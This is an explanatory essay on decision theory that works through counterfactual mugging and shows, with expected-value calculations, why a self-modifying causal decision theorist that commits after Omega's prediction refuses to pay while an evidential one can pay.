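# Son of CDT and Son of EDT in counterfactual mugging when the prediction comes before the switch to updatelessness

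## What is counterfactual mugging, and what does it mean to go updateless?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and what it wants. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicted that the agent would pay on tails. In the standard version, the agent learns about the arrangement too late to prepare for it, after the coin has landed tails.

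The problem comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality. An agent that follows either of the leading theories of rational choice, causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT), refuses to pay once it sees tails, but would have committed itself to paying if warned early enough. An agent that could rewrite its own decision procedure could make that commitment without outside help, but the result depends on when it rewrites itself. If it does so before Omega makes the prediction, both theories lead it to become an agent that pays. If it does so after the prediction but before it learns how the coin fell, a CDT agent becomes one that refuses, while an EDT agent can become one that pays.

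### The bargain before and after the toss

Nesov added conditions that rule out easy reasons for paying. Omega is absolutely honest, so the agent needn't doubt that the $10,000 was on offer. The agent will never meet Omega again, so paying can't benefit it in a later round. The coin is also deterministic, so it lands the same way in nearly all branches of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch. Otherwise, an agent could console itself that a counterpart in another branch collects the money.

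The condition about repetition matters because the problem is harder when the offer is made only once. LessWrong's wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging* records an argument by the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, that an agent who faces the offer repeatedly should pay, because paying now raises its chance of getting $10,000 next time. A causal decision theorist can readily accept that argument.

Since the agent acts only on tails, it has two policies to compare. With a predictor that never errs, they pay as follows:

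| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is far better than refusing, with an expected gain that Nesov puts at $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). After the coin lands tails, the same policy costs $100 and brings in nothing, because the $10,000 would have been paid only if the coin had landed heads.

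Readers of the post disagreed about whether to pay. One asked the others to imagine Omega announcing that it would have given them $10,000 if it had not predicted that they would refuse to pay on tails. Anyone in that position would wish they were the sort of person who pays. Since heads and tails were equally likely, this reader argued, one should be that sort of person and pay on tails. Another reader replied that heads and tails are no longer equally likely for the person Omega is asking, who knows the coin landed tails and can do nothing now to change the chance of a prize.

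Nesov described how an agent with advance warning could commit itself to paying by signing a contract with a third party under which it forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega's request. If the coin then lands tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs $1,000, so the agent needs no unusual theory of rationality to prefer paying. According to LessWrong, people generally agree that an agent who can commit in advance should do so, and they disagree only about an agent who made no commitment.

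### Causal and evidential expected utility

Both theories direct an agent to maximise expected utility, which is an average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable they are. They differ over which probabilities to use. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, slightly simplified, let x stand for everything the agent has observed, a for an act open to it, o for a possible outcome and U(o) for the utility of that outcome. The two theories then value an act like this:

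EDT: V(a) = Σ P(o | x, a) · U(o)

CDT: V(a) = Σ P(o | x, do(a)) · U(o)

The sum in each line runs over all the outcomes. An EDT agent uses ordinary conditional probability and asks how likely each outcome would be if it learned that it had performed a. The "do" in the second line comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models. A CDT agent cuts the links in its causal model that lead into its own act, then sets the act to a. This can change the probabilities only of things causally downstream of the act. Other versions of CDT don't use Pearl's graphs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes several, including one that replaces the conditional probability with the probability of the subjunctive sentence "if the agent were to do a, the outcome would occur." The versions agree in ordinary cases.

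Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the usual example of a case where the two formulas recommend different choices. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time.

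An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction. If it takes one box, the box is full with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is $990,000. If it takes both, the box is full with probability 0.01, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes one box. A CDT agent reasons that its choice cannot change the contents of the box, because the prediction has already been made. If p is its probability that the box is full, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. The CDT agent therefore takes both boxes, and it usually gets only $1,000 because the predictor usually foresees this choice and leaves the box empty.

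### Why both agents refuse after tails

An EDT agent refuses to pay Omega, even though its choice is good evidence about Omega's prediction, as in Newcomb's problem. The EDT and CDT formulas both include the observation x, which here contains the fact that the coin landed tails. Given tails, the probability that Omega hands over $10,000 is zero, so no money depends on the prediction. The EDT agent therefore values paying at −$100 and refusing at $0. The CDT agent reaches the same values by considering what each act would cause.

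Knowing the outcome makes CDT and EDT agree in other problems too. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city if the agent will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT and EDT agents would both keep the $1,000 once they were safely in the city, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind.

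Paying is harder to justify in counterfactual mugging than in the hitchhiker case. A hitchhiker who pays in the city has at least received the ride, but the agent whom Omega asks for $100 has received nothing and never will. The benefit of being a payer goes entirely to a possible self who saw heads. LessWrong classes counterfactual mugging as a "mixed-upside" case for this reason, unlike the hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem.

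### Choosing a policy before looking

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it would commit early to one choice but make the opposite choice when the time came. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* compares this with a familiar human failing. Many people would rather have $200 in a year and a week than $100 in a year, but would take $100 today over $200 next week. Their preference reverses because of how they value delay. In counterfactual mugging, the agent values money the same way throughout and changes its mind because it has learned that the coin fell tails.

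Being updateless removes that cause. An updateless agent works out which policy is best according to some fixed earlier state of belief, where a policy is a rule specifying what to do after each possible observation. It then follows that policy, using its observations to determine which action the policy prescribes but not to reconsider whether the policy was a good one. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call this procedure policy selection and explain that it is "updateless" because the agent picks its policy before it updates on its observations. They trace the idea back to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for making decisions by global policy.

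The best-known proposal of this kind is updateless decision theory (UDT). Wei Dai sketched it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), five months after Nesov's post, though the name came later, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai's first worked example was counterfactual mugging, which he wrote as a short computer program with heads and tails swapped. In the program, Omega's prediction is a calculation about the agent's algorithm. The algorithm adds up its utility over both outcomes of the coin flip, giving each a weight of one half. It keeps the outcome that its observations rule out, so the $10,000 stays in the sum even when Omega asks for money.

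McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the later form of the theory in two steps. Before it receives any input, the algorithm computes for every policy f the expected utility

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where E ranges over the possible histories of the world and M(f, E) is the weight that the algorithm gives to history E on the supposition that it follows f. It stores the policy with the highest total, f\*. On receiving an input X it returns f\*(X), and it never needs to do another calculation of expected utility.

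The agent has to compare whole policies, because if it picks its responses one at a time, it can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from LessWrong, the agent sees the result of a coin flip and then chooses between $10 and $20. It gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that chooses separately for heads and for tails may settle on $10 in both cases, because each choice is best given the other, while an agent that compares policies chooses $20 in both.

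A policy is best only relative to a set of beliefs. A reader of Nesov's post illustrated this with a second predictor, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Let p be the agent's prior probability that it will meet this second predictor rather than Omega. With Nesov's payoffs, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only when p is below about 0.33. "The updateless choice" therefore has no definite meaning until we specify which earlier beliefs the agent keeps. The example is not in itself an objection to updatelessness, since an agent may have excellent grounds for thinking it is more likely to meet Omega.

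The policy an updateless agent chooses also depends on how it ranks policies, not only on its beliefs. UDT, as Soares and Fallenstein describe it, combines two ideas: the agent chooses a policy rather than a single act, and it treats everything that runs the same algorithm as giving the same output. An agent could adopt the first idea without the second and rank policies by what they would cause, as a CDT agent ranks acts, or by what they would be evidence for, as an EDT agent does. Both rankings are updateless, but they may favor different policies.

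### The switch and the agent it produces

An agent built on UDT is updateless from the start. A CDT or EDT agent has to switch to being updateless, by rewriting its own code or binding itself in some other way to follow a given policy from then on. Nesov's contract with its $1,000 penalty is a crude switch that covers a single decision.

"Son of CDT" is the agent that a CDT agent would choose to turn itself into if it could, and "Son of EDT" is the agent that an EDT agent would choose. To find out what Son of CDT does in a problem, we work out which policy a CDT agent would rate highest at the moment of the switch, using the agent's beliefs at that moment and the causal formula. After the switch, a Son follows its policy and no longer uses its parent's formula. If the policy is to pay on tails, it will pay on tails, even though its parent would have refused had it never switched.

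For counterfactual mugging the result depends on the order of three events.

- The prediction is the moment at which Omega fixes its view of what the agent would do on tails. Nesov's post does not say when this happens. LessWrong makes it definite by supposing that Omega takes a detailed scan of the agent at some point and runs a simulation from it.
- The switch is the moment at which the agent adopts its policy.
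- Learning is the moment at which the agent finds out how the coin fell.

The toss itself can come anywhere before the learning. No policy affects the coin, and until the agent has news of the result it gives heads and tails one half each, whether or not the coin is already on the table. There are three orders to consider:

| Order of events | A CDT agent builds | An EDT agent builds |
|---|---|---|
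| Switch, prediction, learning | a payer | a payer |
| Prediction, switch, learning | a refuser | possibly a payer |
| Prediction, learning of tails, switch | a refuser | a refuser |

In the bottom row, the agent switches after seeing tails. It then compares a policy that loses $100 with one that loses nothing, which is the same choice it faced without switching.

### A switch before the prediction

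The top row is the control case. An agent knows that Omega will scan it tomorrow, and it can install any policy today. Suppose that Omega predicts perfectly, that utility is linear in dollars, and that the new policy will certainly persist.

For a CDT agent, the switch causally affects the scan, so installing the paying policy causes Omega to predict payment. Heads then brings $10,000 and tails costs $100, so the policy is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. If the agent installs the refusing policy, it causes Omega to predict refusal and gets $0 whichever way the coin lands, so it installs the paying policy.

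An EDT agent considers how likely each prediction is, given the policy it installs. Since Omega predicts perfectly, the probability of a prediction of payment is 1 given the paying policy and 0 given the refusing policy. The expected values of the two policies are again $4,950 and $0, so the EDT agent also builds a successor that pays.

This agreement follows from a general result by Yudkowsky and Soares, who show that the causal and evidential formulas give identical values whenever the agent's act causes every correlation between that act and the rest of the world. An early switch meets this condition because the new policy is correlated with the prediction only through its effect on the scan. The same holds for a CDT agent that expects to be copied and then to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate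 than if both defect. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, an agent that stays as it is will defect against a defecting copy and score 1, while an agent that first rewrites itself to cooperate will face a cooperating copy and score 2. A CDT agent therefore chooses to rewrite itself before it is copied.

The result doesn't require Omega to be a perfect predictor. Let a be the probability that Omega predicts correctly, whichever policy the agent has. The paying policy is worth ½ × a × $10,000 − $50, and the refusing policy is worth ½ × (1 − a) × $10,000, because Omega sometimes rewards a refuser by mistake. Paying is better when a is greater than 0.505. A predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough because the $10,000 prize is a hundred times the $100 payment.

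A causal decision theorist can accept all this without giving up CDT. In the parallel case of Newcomb's problem, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the position that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to take one box. Applied to Omega, this position implies that the early switch is rational but that later paying the $100, judged as an act on its own, is a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares find it odd to call a theory correct when, by its own standard, its followers should abandon it, but they and their opponents agree on what a CDT agent who switches early would do.

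The two calculations no longer agree when the switch comes late, because Omega has already taken its scan. The policy the agent now installs can't cause the prediction, although the agent may still regard its choice of policy as evidence of what Omega found. According to LessWrong, a CDT agent that has to commit at that point decides to refuse, while an EDT agent agrees to pay.

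## Why does a causal decision theorist who switches after the prediction refuse to pay?

Suppose that Omega scans the agent on Monday and makes its prediction that evening. On Tuesday the agent can rewrite itself to either pay or refuse on tails, and it is certain that the policy it installs will last. On Wednesday it learns how the coin fell. The agent knows this timetable.

Let r be the agent's credence on Tuesday that Omega predicted payment. Nothing the agent does on Tuesday can cause Monday's prediction, so in the CDT formula that probability stays at r whichever policy the agent installs. Heads keeps its probability of one half, and the prediction carries no information about the coin, because it concerns only what the agent would do on tails. That leaves four cases:

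| Coin and prediction | Probability | Install "pay" | Install "refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Omega predicted payment | r/2 | +$10,000 | +$10,000 |
| Heads, Omega predicted refusal | (1 − r)/2 | $0 | $0 |
| Tails, Omega predicted payment | r/2 | −$100 | $0 |
| Tails, Omega predicted refusal | (1 − r)/2 | −$100 | $0 |

Adding up each column gives the two expected values in dollars:

V(pay) = ½ × r × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 5,000r − 50

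V(refuse) = ½ × r × 10,000 = 5,000r

Refusing is better by $50, whatever r is. An agent certain that Omega predicted payment expects $4,950 from paying and $5,000 from refusing, and an agent certain that Omega predicted refusal expects −$50 from paying and $0 from refusing. The agent therefore doesn't need to work out what Omega predicted. If it expects to install the refusing policy and believes that Omega is accurate, it should set r close to zero, but this doesn't affect the comparison.

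A CDT agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem for the same reason. The calculation also shows that not knowing how the coin fell is not enough to make a CDT agent pay. On Wednesday, after seeing tails, the agent refuses because it can no longer win the $10,000. On Tuesday it might still win the $10,000, but its choice of policy doesn't affect the chance of that. A policy of paying has an expected cost of $50 on Tuesday and $100 on Wednesday, with no expected benefit on either day.

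With a prize of B dollars and a price of c dollars, paying is worth ½rB − ½c and refusing is worth ½rB, so the agent refuses even if Omega asks for one cent. A bigger prize doesn't change this, because it adds the same amount to both values. Omega's accuracy, a, mattered in the early switch but appears in neither value here, so after the scan even a perfect predictor gives the agent no reason to pay.

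The agent refuses without hoping to trick Omega. A perfect Omega that scans the agent on Monday foresees what the agent will do on Tuesday, so it predicts refusal and pays nothing on heads. The agent can work this out and expects $0 however the coin lands, whereas an agent that switched on Sunday could expect $4,950. But on Tuesday the CDT agent attributes this loss to what Omega found on Monday, which it can't change.

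The result depends on the agent being nearly sure that the scan has already happened. Suppose Omega is perfect and the agent assigns probability s to the scan not having happened yet. Installing the paying policy then adds s to the probability that Omega predicts payment. That increase is worth $5,000 × s, and the policy costs $50 as before, so the agent installs it if s is above 1%. A CDT agent that suspects it is a simulation run by Omega has a related reason to hesitate before refusing to pay.

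### What a CDT agent turns itself into

According to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent following CDT at time t would rewrite itself into a successor that always does what is best according to the causal counterfactuals drawn at t, which are the agent's picture at t of what each act would cause. An ordinary CDT agent draws new counterfactuals for each decision, so it holds more of the world fixed as more events move into its past. The successor keeps using the counterfactuals drawn at t. If an event was still open to the agent's influence at t, the successor keeps choosing as though it could influence that event, even after the event has happened.

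Soares and Fallenstein call the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of constructing counterfactuals its "optimization target." A CDT agent's optimization target may drift even if its preferences never change. At any given time, CDT recommends stopping the drift, because otherwise the agent will later act on counterfactuals that rank its options differently from its current ones.

If our agent switches on Sunday, its choice can still affect Monday's prediction, so its successor will pay on Wednesday, even though the prediction has been made by then. If the agent switches on Tuesday, it treats the prediction as fixed. Its successor will always do the same, so it will refuse to pay.

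Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the drift with a longer version of the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies. An agent can rewrite itself at time 1, someone copies it at time 2, each copy can rewrite itself at time 3, and the copies play against each other at time 4. Each copy again scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. At time 1, a CDT agent rewrites itself to cooperate, as in the shorter version.

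Suppose the agent misses that chance. Let p be its credence at time 3 that the other copy will cooperate. Installing cooperation has an expected score of 2p, and installing defection has an expected score of 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Defection is better by 1 whatever p is, just as refusing Omega is better by $50 whatever r is. Both copies reason this way, so both defect and score 1, although each would have scored 2 if both had installed cooperation.

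Soares and Fallenstein object that CDT ignores the logical fact that if one of the two copies rewrites itself, so will the other. But they think that if we could change the agent's code after the copying and before the game, we should make it defect, as CDT advises. The other copy would carry on as before, so the change would be a pure gain. A CDT agent at time 3 treats its own choice like this kind of outside interference.

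Likewise, if a stranger whom Omega had not foreseen changed the agent from a payer into a refuser on Tuesday, Omega would still have predicted payment, and the agent would be $50 better off in expectation. The CDT calculation is correct for the stranger, but it is correct for the agent only if an agent may treat its own choice as independent of a prediction about that choice.

### Which predictions the successor responds to

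The Arbital article *Son of CDT* says that the moment when the CDT agent writes the new code has a "magical significance" for the agent that runs it. In Newcomb's problem, Son of CDT takes one box if Omega made its prediction by examining Son of CDT itself, but takes both boxes if Omega examined the original CDT agent and worked out what successor it would write. The two predictions may be equally accurate, but only the first is causally downstream of Son of CDT's creation.

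In Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a CDT agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am, and Omega will make a prediction about it at 9am. The agent wants its successor to take one box if Omega bases the prediction on a brain scan taken at 8am, but both boxes if the scan was taken at 6am. In either case Omega foresees the rewriting and expects the same algorithm to face the boxes, so the cases differ only in whether the rewriting could have affected the scan. The agent also wants its successor to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a clone made after 7am but defect against one made before, even if the earlier clone also gained the power to rewrite itself at 7am and used it in exactly the same way.

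For a CDT agent, whether a switch comes too late depends on when Omega got its information, not when Omega used it. Suppose Omega scans the agent on Monday and runs its simulation on Thursday, using only the scan. A switch on Tuesday is too late to affect the prediction, even though Omega hasn't made the prediction yet.

The information may be much older than that. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher has a copy of an agent's original source code and can release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million to deactivate it. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent knows this and can rewrite itself before the researcher decides. An agent that would reliably refuse would not face the threat, because the researcher would foresee the refusal from the original code.

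A CDT agent nevertheless leaves itself willing to pay. It reasons that the researcher is studying its original code and that no change it makes now can affect what that code implies. If d is its credence that the researcher will release the virus, a successor that pays loses $100 million × d in expectation, and one that refuses loses $150 million × d. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain of the blackmail would spend $49 million to avoid a modification that made it refuse. Switching before the researcher obtained the code wouldn't help either, because the code describes the agent as it was at the start. The CDT agent pays the blackmailer and refuses Omega because in each case it picks the cheaper response to a prediction it regards as beyond its control.

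Arbital summarises Son of CDT as an agent that follows logical decision theory (LDT) for correlations formed after 7am, the time of the switch, and CDT for correlations formed before. LDT is a family of theories, closely related to UDT, in which an agent decides as though it were choosing its algorithm's output everywhere that output matters, including in other agents' predictions. Arbital presents the summary as something believed to be generally true, not as a theorem. The CDT agent doesn't need to know in advance which problems its successor will face, because the rule depends only on when each correlation arose.

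According to Arbital, any agents that Son of CDT creates inherit the same special moment. For example, a successor built at 7am might get a chance to rewrite itself again at noon. If its new version treated noon as the dividing line, it would take both boxes whenever Omega had scanned it at 10am. The 7am agent counted a 10am scan as something it could influence, and its successor still ranks options by the 7am counterfactuals, so the successor builds a version that keeps 7am as the dividing line. For the same reason, an agent that became a refuser on Tuesday won't become a payer if it can rewrite itself again on Wednesday morning.

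Binding a CDT agent from outside doesn't have this lasting effect, because the agent keeps drawing new counterfactuals. Arbital describes a CDT agent that prepares for Newcomb's problem by paying $100 for an assistant to stand by and threaten to shoot it if it takes the transparent box. Once Omega has made its prediction, the same agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away. Nesov's contract with a $1,000 penalty has the same problem. An agent that signed it on Sunday would pay up to $50 to get out of it on Tuesday, and up to $100 on Wednesday after seeing tails, whereas an agent that had rewritten itself on Sunday wouldn't want to undo the change.

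### Would CDT build a successor that gets richer?

One reader of Arbital's account doubted that a CDT agent would build such a divided successor. The reader imagined a CDT agent whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can keep control, hand over to Arbital's divided successor, or hand over to a successor that follows LDT for all correlations, old and new. The LDT successor would do better in Newcomb-like problems where the prediction came before the handover, so it would gain more resources and make more paperclips. The agent can cause this outcome only by building the LDT successor, so the reader argued that, by CDT's standards, the agent should build it. The reader accepted that a CDT agent would never commit itself to acting on correlations that already existed, but thought this didn't settle what kind of successor it would create.

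Another participant replied that CDT makes no distinction between these decisions. A self-modifying agent is in effect a series of agents, each choosing the next, and neither CDT nor LDT gives special weight to acts inside the agent's own head. Building a successor is an act like any other, and it can't cause an earlier prediction. CDT therefore holds past predictions fixed when comparing the options, and the LDT successor "causes" more paperclips only in a sense of the word that CDT rejects.

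In counterfactual mugging, an LDT successor is therefore worth 5,000r − 50 on Tuesday, and the divided successor is worth 5,000r. Since r is the same whichever successor a CDT agent builds, the agent values the divided one 50 higher. With an accurate Omega, agents that build LDT successors do end up richer on average than agents that build divided ones. The CDT agent doesn't count this as a reason to build an LDT successor, because the average compares agents about whom Omega made different predictions.

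The reader then explained that the objection assumed launching a successor would make Omega revise its prediction. If Omega did revise it, a CDT agent would build a successor that pays, but the case would then be an early switch. The disagreement was therefore about how the problem works rather than what CDT recommends, and the reply seems right if Omega won't revise its prediction.

A CDT agent doesn't always have to build exactly the agent that Arbital describes. If it expects never to face a problem based on an old prediction, the divided successor and the LDT successor will do equally well. It might even choose the LDT successor because the code is simpler, provided that the saving was greater than the expected loss on old predictions. A future reward could also lead it to build a successor that pays. If someone were going to examine the agent on Friday and give it $60 for being the kind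 of agent that pays Omega, then installing the paying policy on Tuesday would be worth $10 more than refusing. Nesov's conditions are meant to exclude such side benefits.

A related objection is that Son of CDT could be almost any program, since the best program to install depends on how others will treat it. An agent that expected large rewards for choosing whichever option came first in the alphabet might rewrite itself to choose alphabetically. Arbital answers such examples by distinguishing problems that depend only on what an agent does from problems that also depend on why it does it. Counterfactual mugging is the first kind, because Omega responds only to the agent's behavior. The objection is a good reason not to treat "LDT after 7am, CDT before" as a complete description of Son of CDT in every environment, but it doesn't change the result for counterfactual mugging.

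The same question arises in bargaining, a less artificial setting. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a division of $10, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. According to Arbital, if an LDT agent and a CDT agent know each other's code, the LDT agent can be expected to get $9 in either role, because it can hold out for a large share and the CDT agent will settle for what is left. In another online exchange, one participant suggested that a CDT agent could avoid this by replacing itself with a tougher negotiator before meeting such an opponent. The reply was that the opponent could predict the replacement and decide in advance to reject its offers too. The CDT agent would see no connection between its choice of replacement and the opponent's decision, so it would build a replacement that gives in.

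Which side is right depends, I would say in Arbital's terms, on when the correlation arose.

A CDT agent will build a tough negotiator if the opponent sets its terms after reading the new negotiator's code, because building one then causes better terms. If the opponent instead bases its terms only on what it knows about the original CDT agent, that agent regards the terms as settled and builds a negotiator that accepts them.

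### Committing now and having committed at birth

An updateless version of CDT can pay in counterfactual mugging, unlike a CDT agent that switches after the prediction, because it chooses its policy earlier. *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a forum post comparing causal and evidential reasoning, uses "updateless" for the theory we get by asking another decision theory to choose a policy at the start of the agent's existence. Updateless CDT therefore follows the policy that a CDT agent would have chosen at birth. If Omega scanned the agent after that, paying and refusing have the same expected values as they do for an early switch, so updateless CDT pays, even on Wednesday after tails.

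An agent could apply this rule retroactively. It would ask what its newborn self would have committed to and then act accordingly, although it never made the commitment. Son of CDT looks forward from the moment of an actual switch. The two coincide if the agent makes its switch at birth. Otherwise they differ over any prediction based on information from between birth and the switch:

| When Omega got its information | Ordinary CDT agent | Son of CDT | CDT policy chosen at birth |
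|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's birth | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Between birth and the switch | refuses | refuses | pays |
| After the switch | refuses | pays | pays |

In the top row, Omega predicts from the agent's blueprint. A policy chosen at birth comes too late to affect the blueprint, so, as Soares and Fallenstein note, an updateless variant of CDT still pays in Retro Blackmail. One reader of their paper suggested acting on whatever a CDT agent would have committed to before the universe began. The reply was that even this would miss some correlations. For example, two alien species might build AIs too far apart for any signal to have passed between them, and the AIs might later meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their decisions could be correlated because their algorithms were alike, even though neither AI could have influenced the other at any earlier time.

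On Tuesday, a CDT agent could adopt the retroactive rule, but it would have to judge that choice by its causal effects from Tuesday on. The rule leads to the same actions as Son of CDT when predictions are based on later information. If a prediction is based on earlier information, an agent following the rule sometimes gives up money to match a policy that might have affected the prediction if adopted in time. In counterfactual mugging, this costs $50 in expectation and, by the agent's Tuesday calculation, gains nothing.

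The agent can admit that its earlier self would have chosen differently. If Omega predicts perfectly, the agent would have paid up to $4,950 on Sunday for the chance to become a payer, and on Tuesday it would pay up to $50 to avoid becoming one. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Arbital quotes, defends a similar attitude in Newcomb's problem. His causal decision theorist, Rachel, wishes she were the type of person for whom the predictor leaves the million dollars, but she still thinks it right to take the extra thousand. She envies that type of person's options without approving of their choice. Likewise, the agent can install the refusing policy on Tuesday while wishing that Omega had scanned a payer on Monday.

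## How can an evidential decision theorist reason itself into paying?

An EDT agent faces the same timetable, with the prediction on Monday, the switch on Tuesday and the news of the coin on Wednesday. It agrees with the CDT agent that nothing it does on Tuesday can change Monday's prediction. But it doesn't know what Omega predicted, and the prediction was about the choice it is making on Tuesday. If it installs the paying policy, that is evidence that Omega predicted it would.

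Stastny states this argument in words in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*. Omega tells an agent that has already gone updateless that the prediction came before the switch. Son of CDT refuses to pay, but Son of EDT "can still reason itself into paying up," because going updateless was evidence about what Omega had predicted. The numbers follow from the EDT formula.

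### What the switch reveals about Monday

The agent's state on Monday affects both what Omega finds in the scan and what the agent chooses on Tuesday, so the prediction and the choice are correlated, although neither causes the other. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) represents cases like this with a "hidden state," which contains facts about the agent that it can't inspect and that may influence both its acts and what happens to it. In this model, CDT and EDT differ only in that an EDT agent lets the act it is considering change the probability of each hidden state.

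Let a again be the probability that Omega predicted correctly, given either policy. If the agent installs the paying policy, Omega predicted payment with probability a. If it installs the refusing policy, Omega predicted payment only if it made a mistake, which has probability 1 − a. The coin has even odds in both cases, since it is independent of both the scan and the choice.

| Coin and prediction | Probability given "pay" | Payoff | Probability given "refuse" | Payoff |
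|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Omega predicted payment | a/2 | +$10,000 | (1 − a)/2 | +$10,000 |
| Heads, Omega predicted refusal | (1 − a)/2 | $0 | a/2 | $0 |
| Tails, either prediction | 1/2 | −$100 | 1/2 | $0 |

Multiplying and adding gives the two expected values in dollars:

V(pay) = ½ × a × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 5,000a − 50

V(refuse) = ½ × (1 − a) × 10,000 = 5,000(1 − a)

With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, paying has an expected value of $4,900 and refusing has an expected value of $50, so the EDT agent installs the paying policy. It does so only because of the heads case. The policy costs $100 if the coin landed tails, but on Tuesday the agent still thinks heads is as likely as tails, and installing the policy is evidence that it will receive more if the coin landed heads.

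An agent of either kind reaches these same values when it switches before the scan. An EDT agent is indifferent between switching on Sunday and switching on Tuesday, provided that Omega is equally accurate about both. The CDT agent isn't, because on Tuesday it has to use a single probability, r, in both calculations.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, admit that it can seem strange for an act on Tuesday to alter the probability of an event on Monday. They reply that an agent working out an act's utility wants to consider only worlds in which it performs that act, and the conditional probability is how likely the earlier event is in those worlds. In most worlds where our agent installs the paying policy, Omega predicted payment, and the agent can take this into account without believing that it has changed anything about Monday.

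### How accurate Omega has to be

Since the values match those of an early switch, so does the threshold: paying is better when a is above 0.505. With a prize of B dollars and a price of c dollars, the condition becomes

a > ½ + c/(2B)

so a higher price calls for a better predictor. If Omega asked for $5,000, it would have to be right more than 75% of the time. If it is right 99% of the time, the EDT agent will install a policy of paying any price below $9,800.

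Newcomb's problem has a similarly low threshold. In Everitt and colleagues' version, an EDT agent takes one box as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. They argue that when the stakes are high enough, a predictor only slightly better than chance creates such a problem, and suggest that employers judging whether an employee will be trustworthy may be such predictors.

The agent's choice depends on how much more likely a prediction of payment is given the paying policy than given the refusing policy. Each percentage point of that difference is worth $50, and paying has an expected cost of $50, so the difference must exceed one point for the agent to choose the paying policy. Omega's overall record doesn't measure this difference, so it is the wrong measure of a. Suppose that 99% of agents pay, and that Omega predicts payment for everyone without looking at them. Omega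 is right 99% of the time, but it would have made the same prediction whichever policy our agent installed, so the switch is no evidence about the prediction.

The agent can decide to pay even if it starts out thinking that Omega probably predicted refusal. Suppose that on Tuesday morning it thinks there is only a 10% chance that Omega predicted payment, and that agents install the paying policy 99% of the time when Omega predicted payment and 1% of the time when Omega predicted refusal. By Bayes' rule, the chance that Omega predicted payment is then about 92% if the agent installs the paying policy and about 0.1% if it installs the refusing policy. The paying policy is therefore worth about $4,533, and the refusing policy about $6.

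### A thousand agents of each kind

Suppose 1,000 EDT agents and 1,000 CDT agents all switch on Tuesday. Omega is right about 99% of the agents in each group, and the coin lands heads for exactly half of them, whatever Omega predicted. All the EDT agents install the policy of paying, and all the CDT agents that of refusing.

| | 1,000 EDT agents | 1,000 CDT agents |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Omega predicted payment | 495 win $10,000 | 5 win $10,000 |
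| Heads, Omega predicted refusal | 5 get nothing | 495 get nothing |
| Tails | 500 lose $100 | 500 lose nothing |
| Total winnings | $4,900,000 | $50,000 |
| Average | $4,900 | $50 |

More than half of the EDT agents finish no richer than they began, and 500 finish poorer. The group is far ahead on average because 495 win the prize, compared with five of the CDT agents.

When the agents are sorted by what Omega predicted, the CDT agents do better in each group. Omega predicted payment for 990 of the EDT agents, who average $4,950, and for ten of the CDT agents, who average $5,000. It predicted refusal for the other ten EDT agents, who average −$50, and for the other 990 CDT agents, who average nothing. Refusing is better by $50 whichever prediction Omega made, which agrees with the CDT calculation. The EDT agents are richer overall because Omega predicted payment for nearly all of them. Supporters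 of both theories can accept these figures and still disagree about whether they show which choice was rational.

### An Omega that foresees the argument

Omega can predict payment even though the agent it scans on Monday is an ordinary EDT agent, which would refuse to pay after seeing tails. Omega has to predict what the agent will do on Wednesday, and by then the agent may have rewritten itself. If Omega knows that the agent can do this on Tuesday, it can work out that the agent will compare the two policies, find that paying is worth more, and install the paying policy. Omega therefore predicts payment.

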